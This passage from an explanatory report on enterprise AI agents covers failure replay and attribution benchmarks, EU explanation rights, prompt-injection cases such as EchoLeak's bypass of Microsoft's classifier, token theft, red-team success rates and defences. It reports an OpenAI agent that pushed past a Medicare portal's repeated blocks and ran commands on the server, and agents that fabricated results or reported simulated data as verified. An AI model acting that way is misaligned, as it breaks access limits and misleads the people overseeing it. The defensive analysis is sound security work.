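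*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that automates these tests. The software can replace a tool return, force a different action, edit the history or switch to another model. It can also have the model repeat a single decision with nothing changed, which helps find the point where the outcome became fixed.

Suppose the agent accepts the $14.20 price at step 4 and pays at step 6. Repeating step 6 leads to the same payment, because the text before it already contains the decision. Repeating step 4 sometimes prevents the payment, and so does repeating step 2, but only because step 4 is then repeated too. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where repeating it still clearly changes the outcome, which here is step 4.

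Two causes can also work together. If the agent overpays only when both the record and a saved note list $14.20, correcting either one prevents the error, so each would appear to be responsible for 100% of it. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could occur. Here, the overpayment results from whichever source goes wrong second, and each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the responsibility.

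In an artificial test with two such steps and a third that didn't matter, Shah's software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the first two and about zero to the third. The first two values add up to roughly the correct total of 0.91. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases like this one, where the cause was known in advance.

### What a replay needs from the original run

Replaying the valve payment requires the model version and tool returns in the audit trail, plus the exact text the model received, the model's settings and the contents of the databases at the time. If the provider has retired the model, a replay tests a different agent.

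Even with all of this, the replay may not match the original run word for word. Shah notes that hosted models can still give different answers with the randomness setting at zero, partly because the provider's computers process requests in groups of varying size. A model run on the company's own computer, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how easily a saved state can be incomplete. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and restored copies from 24 saved states. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

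The software had not saved its position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. The final score had matched even before this fix, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

The manufacturer should therefore replay the run with nothing changed before testing possible causes. If the agent overpays in only 1 of 20 unchanged replays, either the original error was rare or the replay lacks something that contributed to it.

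The company also has to correct whatever else the error changed. In the Brandt example, if it corrects the account in the supplier's row but leaves the old note in memory, a replay could end in another wrong payment. The investigator might then conclude that the row had played no part, although the same mistake in run 1 had produced both the row and the note.

Some methods predict the result of a change without running it. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and runs the rest of the task where it can, and otherwise predicts the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs an executed test, because reading a finished trace can't show whether something caused the behaviour or merely occurred alongside it.

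### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

Testing every step of a 100-step run with 40 replays each would take 4,000 replays, so an investigator needs a short list of steps likely to contain the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well language models can produce that list. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

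The experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best language-model accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Later methods did better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one from later in 2025 that found the right step in 36.2% of cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on Who&When, but finding the step remained much harder than finding the agent. Part of the difficulty is that the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) estimates that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

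People also find long traces harder to label. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks that averaged 120. The coding tasks may have been harder to label for reasons other than length.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The cause of each failure is therefore known, but a planted error can leave clues that a real one wouldn't.

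*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long. The models found the planted error in 56% to 59% of runs. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found it in every run. Models that the researchers trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A near-perfect score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool can investigate real ones.

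Xu and Gao also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 55 failures that agents had caused on their own. Each model located the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them, with a margin of error of about 13 points. A company could use such a model to choose which steps to replay first, but it should expect the model to be wrong almost half the time.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is the work closest to the problem of a wrong business record. Zhu and Pu generated 216 faulty runs in which a component chose a valid reference to the wrong ticket, document or order, and later components updated the wrong record without any error message. With full traces, five models found the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model.

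When Zhu and Pu reduced the traces to the general-purpose fields of two common logging formats, the models still recognised nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When they removed only the reference that each component had chosen, no model found the origin of any failure. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a log that omitted which supplier record it had selected.

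Some traces fit two different origins equally well, so the correct answer is that the origin can't be determined. Two of the five models still named one every time, even when instructed to do so only if the evidence supported it. A confident diagnosis from such a model could lead the company to repair the wrong component.

Similar symptoms can also have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examines 1,196 failures reported on GitHub. An agent that keeps repeating a failed request may be ignoring the error message, or it may be sending a valid request to an outside service that has changed. The first fault calls for a limit on retries and the second for an updated connection.

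*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, software that diagnoses and repairs failed workflows. FlowFixer has a language model write rules for each step, such as a rule that a travel plan must stay within budget. It rates steps that break many rules or come early as more likely to be at fault, then proposes a change and tests it. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of failed workflows from three commercial and open platforms. A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, since a later step can compensate for an earlier fault.

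When an agent has copied a wrong value, an investigator can often start with a text search. The manufacturer knows the agent paid $14.20, so it can search the trace for where that number first appears, in the invoice and the supplier record. This works less well when the fault is a bad decision.

### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined where errors began and what happened to them afterwards in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When and 7 from another collection. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each complete trace and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure.

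The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, or at step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure typically became visible after a further two-thirds of the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed, and in another 11%, an agent had misread or dropped something it had received.

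In 72% of runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace while the agents could still have corrected it, but in 88% of those runs they did not act on it. Usually the agent that received the evidence never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

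An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or value that later steps relied on. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

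They also found that some of the benchmark's labels are misleading. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from one carefully designed system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Tools that score well on these runs may have learned to identify the wrong component as the cause.

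The reliability of Claude's annotations is uncertain because no people independently labelled the same details. Its starting points could be compared with the human labels in Who&When, and were within one step of them in 59% of runs. Claude's starting point was earlier than the human label in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. The earlier placements make sense because Claude was looking for the first fault rather than the decisive one.

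The early onset of errors may also be due partly to the data. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, whereas the critical errors in *TRAJDEBUG* often came in the middle or later. An investigator who reads only the first fifth of a trace could therefore miss the error.

All 95 runs came from benchmarks, mostly questions and programming tasks in isolated test environments. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about payments. It included only failed runs, but successful runs may also contain contradictory evidence, so a control that stopped the agent at every contradiction might hold many correct payments. Warnings were also easier for the annotator to recognise in hindsight than they would have been during the run.

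### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, some people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A loan applicant could use the GDPR to challenge a decision on the loan, but Brandt Fittings GmbH couldn't use it to challenge a payment because it protects people rather than companies.

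Having an employee make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agent whose recommendations employees almost always approve.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

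An agent's own account would probably not meet that standard, because it may not describe what the agent did. Replaying the decision with one input changed comes closer to meeting it. If a company reran a rejected loan application 20 times with a higher income and the agent approved it in 19, the company could tell the applicant that income was decisive. The company would also need to explain which data the agent used and how the agent's decision fitted into its process. The ruling concerned credit scoring, so courts might treat a language-model agent differently.

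Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements if the person asks, so forwarding a paragraph from the agent would be risky here too.

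It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose main rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so someone could argue that it already applies. An applicant can more safely assume that it will be of little practical use before the later date, though the GDPR right doesn't depend on that date.

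### Simpler rules that people can inspect

Some researchers think high-stakes decisions shouldn't need this kind of investigation. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation produced after the fact can misrepresent the model it describes. She recommended models that people can read directly, which she said are often about as accurate as complex ones on well-structured data.

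This approach suits the valve payment. A rule could hold any invoice whose unit price differs from the contract price, and those two prices would fully explain the hold.

The usual reply is that companies turned from scripts to agents because much business data isn't well structured. A set of rules large enough to handle every exception could also become too complicated for anyone to understand.

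Readable rules can still produce bad decisions, as the false accusations by Michigan's rule-based fraud system showed. A rule can also accurately explain a decision based on bad data. If the rule compared the invoice with the supplier record instead of the contract, the $14.20 price would pass, and the explanation that the invoice matched the record would be correct.

The manufacturer can use different approaches for different steps. A language model can read the invoice and find the relevant clause in the contract, while a short rule compares the prices and decides whether to pay. An employee can then check the model's part by looking at the two documents, without working out why the model wrote what it did. This is harder for decisions with no simple rule, such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund, where the company would still need replays to find out what the agent responded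 to.

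## Assessing the security exposure an agent adds

An investigator who traces a wrong payment to its source may find that someone put the wrong value there on purpose. A company can work out in advance what an attacker could do through its agent. To do this, it needs a map of the agent's connections and evidence about how often attacks succeed, and it needs to know which defences still work when the model fails.

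### Mapping the exposure

The map shows what the agent can read, which of that material outsiders can write, what the agent can change, and where it can send data. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, it might look like this.

| Part of the system | Can the agent read it? | Which outsiders can write to it? | Can the agent change it? | Can data leave through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Yes | Anyone who has the address | Yes, by filing messages | Yes, in replies |
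| Supplier table | Yes | Suppliers, if staff or the agent copy in their details | Yes | No |
| Contract archive | Yes | Suppliers, who draft some of the contracts | No | No |
| Saved notes | Yes | Anyone whose document the agent takes notes on | Yes | No |
| Web search | Yes | Anyone with a website | No | Yes, in the search terms |
| Payment tool | Only confirmations | Nobody directly | Yes, up to $5,000 per invoice | Yes, in the payment reference |

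The company should fill in the table from the permissions of the agent's login, because the agent's instructions don't limit what the login can open. If the agent used M. Keller's login, as it did in the Brandt example, the table would have to include everything Keller can reach.

The third column is the easiest to get wrong. For example, many values in a supplier table originally came from suppliers' emails, even though the table looks internal. Not giving suppliers the mailbox's address, as Microsoft suggests, shortens the list in this column.

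The company can then pair each source of outside text with each thing the agent can change or send. The invoice agent has five sources, four things it can change and three ways to send data out, which makes 35 pairs. Most lead to nothing worse than a misfiled email, so the review should start with the pairs that end in a payment or a leak.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Suppose a stranger emails an invoice with a line asking for other suppliers' prices, and the agent that processes it can look up those prices and reply. No employee approved the request, but the agent's language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell that this line is only data.

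Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and an outward channel the "lethal trifecta". Data theft by this route needs all three: private data to steal, untrusted text to carry the stranger's instructions, and an outward channel to send the data out. The manufacturer could probably do without web search, and it could limit the agent's replies to a few fixed sentences.

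An agent that can't send data out can still do other kinds of harm. It could delete records, for example, or if it reads invoices from strangers and can make payments, a fraudster could use an invoice to trick it into sending money.

The stranger in this example isn't authorized to see the supplier table, but the agent is, so the database accepts the agent's login and returns the prices. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

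Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as both a weakness of the model and a way around permissions. They recommend establishing whose authority the agent is using and, at every tool call, checking where the text that prompted the action came from. The agent may read prices when Keller's task requires it, but not because of an instruction in a stranger's PDF. A mailbox needs particular care because the agent has permission to read it and strangers supply its contents.

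The paper reviews 89 sources but doesn't test a system. It identifies two main gaps in current practice: enforcing permissions at each tool call, and limiting what an agent can accumulate through many steps that are each allowed.

### Four ways in

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker talks to the agent, and indirect when the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. An invoice agent that takes instructions only from employees mainly faces indirect injection, which an attacker can attempt without an account at the company.

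A planted entry works the same way but takes effect only when the agent retrieves it. Many agents search a store of documents and add the best-matching passages to the model's input, so one hostile document can affect the answer to every question it is retrieved for. An entry in the agent's saved notes can also outlast the run that created it, as the Brandt note did. Blocking the sender afterwards doesn't remove the document or the note.

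Compromised tools are harder to spot because the company chose them. Whoever controls a tool can falsify its results and read any data the agent sends it. They can also change the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use.

An attacker who steals an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password, doesn't have to deceive the model. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) warn in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that an attacker could steal such a token, or pose as a trusted agent, to issue commands and read sensitive data. With the invoice agent's token, an attacker could call the payment tool directly, and no instruction to the model would prevent it.

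### When someone chooses the error

The agent treats both honest mistakes and planted values as trustworthy input, but an attacker chooses the value and when to plant it. Attackers will choose plausible values, which agents adopt far more often than absurd ones. If they learn that the agent can pay up to $5,000, they can ask for $4,900. They can also wait to send false bank details until a supplier has announced that it is changing banks.

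Estimates based on past mistakes can be too low because a fraudster picks a supplier with large bills, while a typing error affects one at random. A forger can also send the same false letter to two otherwise independent sources.

Planted data can be a false statement with no instruction in it. For example, a filter that looks for commands would let through a forged letter giving a supplier's new account number. A phone call to the supplier would expose the wrong number, whether it came from a forgery or an honest mistake.

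### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a customer's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions that Copilot could retrieve later, while answering an employee's unrelated question. These instructions led Copilot to put private data into a web address, which carried the data to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack depended on all three parts of Willison's combination.

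In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past two of Microsoft's defences, first a classifier built to detect prompt injection and then the removal of links. Each defence looked for a particular form of attack, and the researchers found forms it missed.

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment made three days after the flaw became public. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) still contained that assessment in November 2026.

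Customers would have struggled to confirm this themselves, because Copilot's audit log still left out some of the files Copilot had used. The flaw's severity scores, which don't measure how many companies lost data, were 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score was higher partly because Microsoft counted effects on systems beyond Copilot.

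### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Salesloft Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to enter those companies' Salesforce accounts.

The main first-hand account is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). It dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, including account records, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Support cases are a likely place to find these because people sometimes paste passwords into them when asking for help.

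On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Eight days later, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", though the attacker may not have taken data from all of them. Google's written account gives no number. The attacker deleted its query jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could still check what the attacker had read.

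The published account describes no deception of Drift's model, so perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the theft. The attack also resembles a shared-cause error, since tokens stolen from one supplier exposed hundreds of its customers at once. A company's exposure map should therefore include every vendor that holds a token for its systems and what each token allows.

### ServiceNow's impersonation flaw

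ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, including AI agents that can carry them out. *BodySnatcher* (2026), by the security company AppOmni, describes a flaw made public in January 2026 that let an outsider pose as an employee and run agents with that employee's permissions. The outsider needed only the employee's email address, not a password. If the employee was an administrator, an agent could create a new account with full access for the attacker.

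ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts by the end of October 2025, and neither company reported an actual attack. This case is an example of the confused deputy problem that involves no hidden text, because the agents carried out a properly formed request when the platform had not verified who made it.

### The Medicare portal, where there was no attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament that November, reports that OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. Before opening the files, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another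 government body.

The Medicare portal repeatedly blocked the OpenAI agent's requests, but the agent tried other methods until one worked, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

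OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details. The government had also found no evidence of access to personal data when it announced the breach. The portal held aggregate statistics on a system separate from the one that processes claims.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed a public address for security tips on 10 September, and Services Australia read the message the next day, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

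Other incidents from the same period are less clear. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations about its agents' activity. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reports that, according to OpenAI, a notification doesn't necessarily mean a security incident, and most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research. The number of notifications is therefore a poor estimate of the number of breaches. Transluce, a research lab, found three further cases in which agents looked for weaknesses in websites, but saw no evidence that they had broken in.

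The Medicare agent differed from an enterprise agent in ways that affect the risk. It was an internal system under evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it could reach websites across the internet. It had no permission to use the server and got in through a software flaw. A company's invoice agent normally runs on a released model and uses company-issued logins. If it exceeds its authority, it will more likely use a permission it already has for something nobody intended, such as changing a supplier's bank details to make a payment go through.

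The persistence could be similar, though, so a company should treat a series of refused requests as a reason to stop the agent and block connections to addresses the agent doesn't need. Companies also have to expect visits from other people's agents. Services Australia hadn't deployed this agent, but it still had to investigate the breach and take an old portal offline.

Australia's review of the case produced 18 recommendations in November 2026, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The proposals include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines and a new criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

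### How often attacks succeed in tests

The two largest public tests were competitions run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The developers had an interest in the results, but participants saw only anonymous names for the models they attacked.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, describes a smaller official evaluation of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office.

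| Test | What attackers faced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | 22 models in 44 scenarios; about 1.8 million attempts | Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7% |
| Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models in 41 scenarios; about 272,000 attempts, all indirect | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
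| US AI Safety Institute | One model | The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81% |

In the first competition, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents for a month in the spring of 2025. They got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour. Among attacks that aimed to trigger a forbidden action, the category closest to an unauthorised payment, indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%.

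The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single attempt made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with 10 to 100 attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. Larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

The second competition was harder for attackers because they had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). But at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes across the models continued at a fairly steady rate, so the contest didn't exhaust the models' weaknesses.

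The fall from 27.1% to single figures doesn't show how much agents improved in a year. The first competition counted sessions, in which an attacker could send several messages, while the second counted single attempts and required the agent to conceal the harmful action. Concealment matters less once a company has lost money. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, whether or not they concealed it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%.

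The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds for a single-turn attack. A real attacker might have several turns, though. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that companies may switch on, and newer models have since appeared.

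The official evaluation shows how an old test can understate an agent's exposure. The attack success rate against the same model rose from 11% to 81% when the testers wrote attacks for it specifically instead of reusing published ones. Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because the model's responses varied.

A company can test its own agent with hostile invoices and a dummy payment tool, just as it can test it with planted errors. But passing the hostile-invoice test is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because an attacker can respond to 300 failed attacks by writing a different one.

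### Why a low rate isn't enough

If each hostile message has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n independent messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per hostile message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Sending 500 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 5%, the manufacturer would need an agent that fails on no more than about one hostile message in 10,000.

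The formula treats messages as independent, which real ones may not be. If an attacker sends 500 copies of a text that the model always ignores, all 500 fail. Limiting how many messages the agent accepts from one sender can also help, although an attacker can use many addresses.

Many companies build agents on models that anyone can use, so an attacker can also test hundreds of texts privately and send only the one that works. In the second competition, when researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. At 50% per message, five messages would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The attacker's copy won't contain the company's own instructions and tools, which should lower the chance of success by an unknown amount.

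Switching models offers only partial protection, because the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models in 44% to 81% of trials. A second model from another developer, added to check the first, could therefore fail on the same message.

### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make an attack less likely to succeed, while others rule out certain results even if it does.

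| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hostile text | Nothing | New wording, or a false fact with no instruction in it | Holds some genuine messages |
| Training the model to resist | Nothing | Some attacks still succeed | Some refusals of genuine requests |
| Least privilege | The agent's login can't do what the company hasn't allowed | Misuse of the permissions that remain | Unusual tasks need a person |
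| Short-lived credentials | A stolen token expires | Theft before expiry, or theft of the means to renew it | Renewal failures can interrupt work |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action | Outside text can't add or replace a step | A false value within a permitted step | The agent can't follow genuine instructions in documents |

The guarantees in the last three rows hold only if the company has set up the software correctly, and ServiceNow's flaw shows that this isn't certain.

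A filter can still be worth having. If it stops nine hostile messages in ten, a 1% success rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of any success in 500 messages falls from 99% to 39%. This assumes that the messages it misses are no more likely to succeed than the rest, but they may be the most sophisticated ones, as EchoLeak was. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. A filter that wrongly holds 1% of genuine invoices would also add 12 a day to the manufacturer's queue.

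Training can make a model much more resistant to attacks. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the open-weight models in the competition, which included one that Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, SecAlign-70B, were generally among the less resistant. A company can't confirm by inspecting a model that its training will protect it against the next attack.

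Least privilege starts with giving the agent its own account. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether it is allowed. A valid login provides only authentication. In a well-designed system, permissions also shrink as one agent passes work to another. If Keller may approve payments up to $5,000, the invoice agent should have no higher limit, and a helper agent that reads PDFs should have no access to payments.

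An attacker can still do some damage when an agent's permissions are narrow. The invoice agent has to read bank details and make payments, so an attacker who controls it can misuse both. The company can remove the agent's access to payroll, contracts that aren't relevant to the current invoices, and the tool that changes bank accounts. Someone then has to change bank accounts by hand, which takes longer but also blocks the write-back loop in the Brandt example.

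Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old file. But many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking a person. Anyone who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access until someone cancels it. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens. Tying a token to one computer or network address would limit a thief further, unless the thief is already on that computer.

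### Separating the text from the decision

The most ambitious defences change how the agent works so that a hostile sentence has no way to choose an action. Applied to the invoice agent, the design has four steps:

1. One model sees Keller's request but no outside text. It writes a fixed plan: read the invoice, find the supplier, compare the amounts, then pay or hold.
2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only fill in fields such as the supplier number and the amount.
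3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a rule. For example, the account number must come from the supplier table and never from an email.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send out other suppliers' prices, the second model might be misled by it, but it has no tool for sending them. It could put the wrong text in a field, but the software would reject that text or treat it as a strange supplier number, and the plan wouldn't change.

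The design guarantees that the invoice can't turn a payment task into some other task, but it can't correct false values. If a forger had already changed the supplier table, the fourth step would pass the forged account. The second model could also report $4,900 instead of $490, so the company still needs to check the amount against the order.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard collection, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because people do ask agents to follow instructions in documents. If an employee writes "do whatever the customer asks for in this email", the agent's action has to depend on what the email says.

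The loss should be smaller for paying invoices, where nearly every case follows the same plan, than for a general office assistant. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted input from controlling them, since training alone hadn't protected any of the models they tested.

### What official guidance recommends

Official advice increasingly assumes that some attacks will succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that companies may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk uses, which would rule out an agent with free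 access to the company's bank account.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). A separate entry, "excessive agency", covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than their work needs. The manufacturer could address these three faults, respectively, by removing web search, lowering the payment limit, or requiring approval for a new bank account. Each change would make a different set of attacks harmless.

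In the evaluation above, NIST recommends updating attacks for each new system, repeating them, and reporting results for each type of harmful task. An average can hide the result that matters most. If attacks succeed 1% of the time overall but 10% when the attacker requests a payment, the agent's permissions should be based on the 10% figure.

Under these recommendations, the invoice agent would have its own login and no web search, choose its replies from a fixed list, and pay only accounts that someone has confirmed by phone. Clerks would have to handle new suppliers and unusual requests, and a few invoices would be paid late. A fraudster who got a hostile invoice past the model could still make the agent pay a genuine supplier too early or too much, but the money would go to a firm the company can contact.

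## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

In the pricing example, the manufacturer noticed the fault after 14 days, then took another three to find the cause and halt the payments. If it had halted payments as soon as someone suspected a fault, it would have avoided 108 wrong payments and saved $43,200. During a halt, clerks must pay urgent invoices by hand and some suppliers will get their money late, but a late payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong one.

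### The order of work

The table applies the full sequence to the pricing error.

| Step | What the manufacturer does | What goes wrong if this comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block further actions | Switches off the payment tool, and holds queued payments and scheduled runs | The agent keeps overpaying while people investigate |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's logins and tokens, including those that renew access | Another program or an intruder can still use the agent's access |
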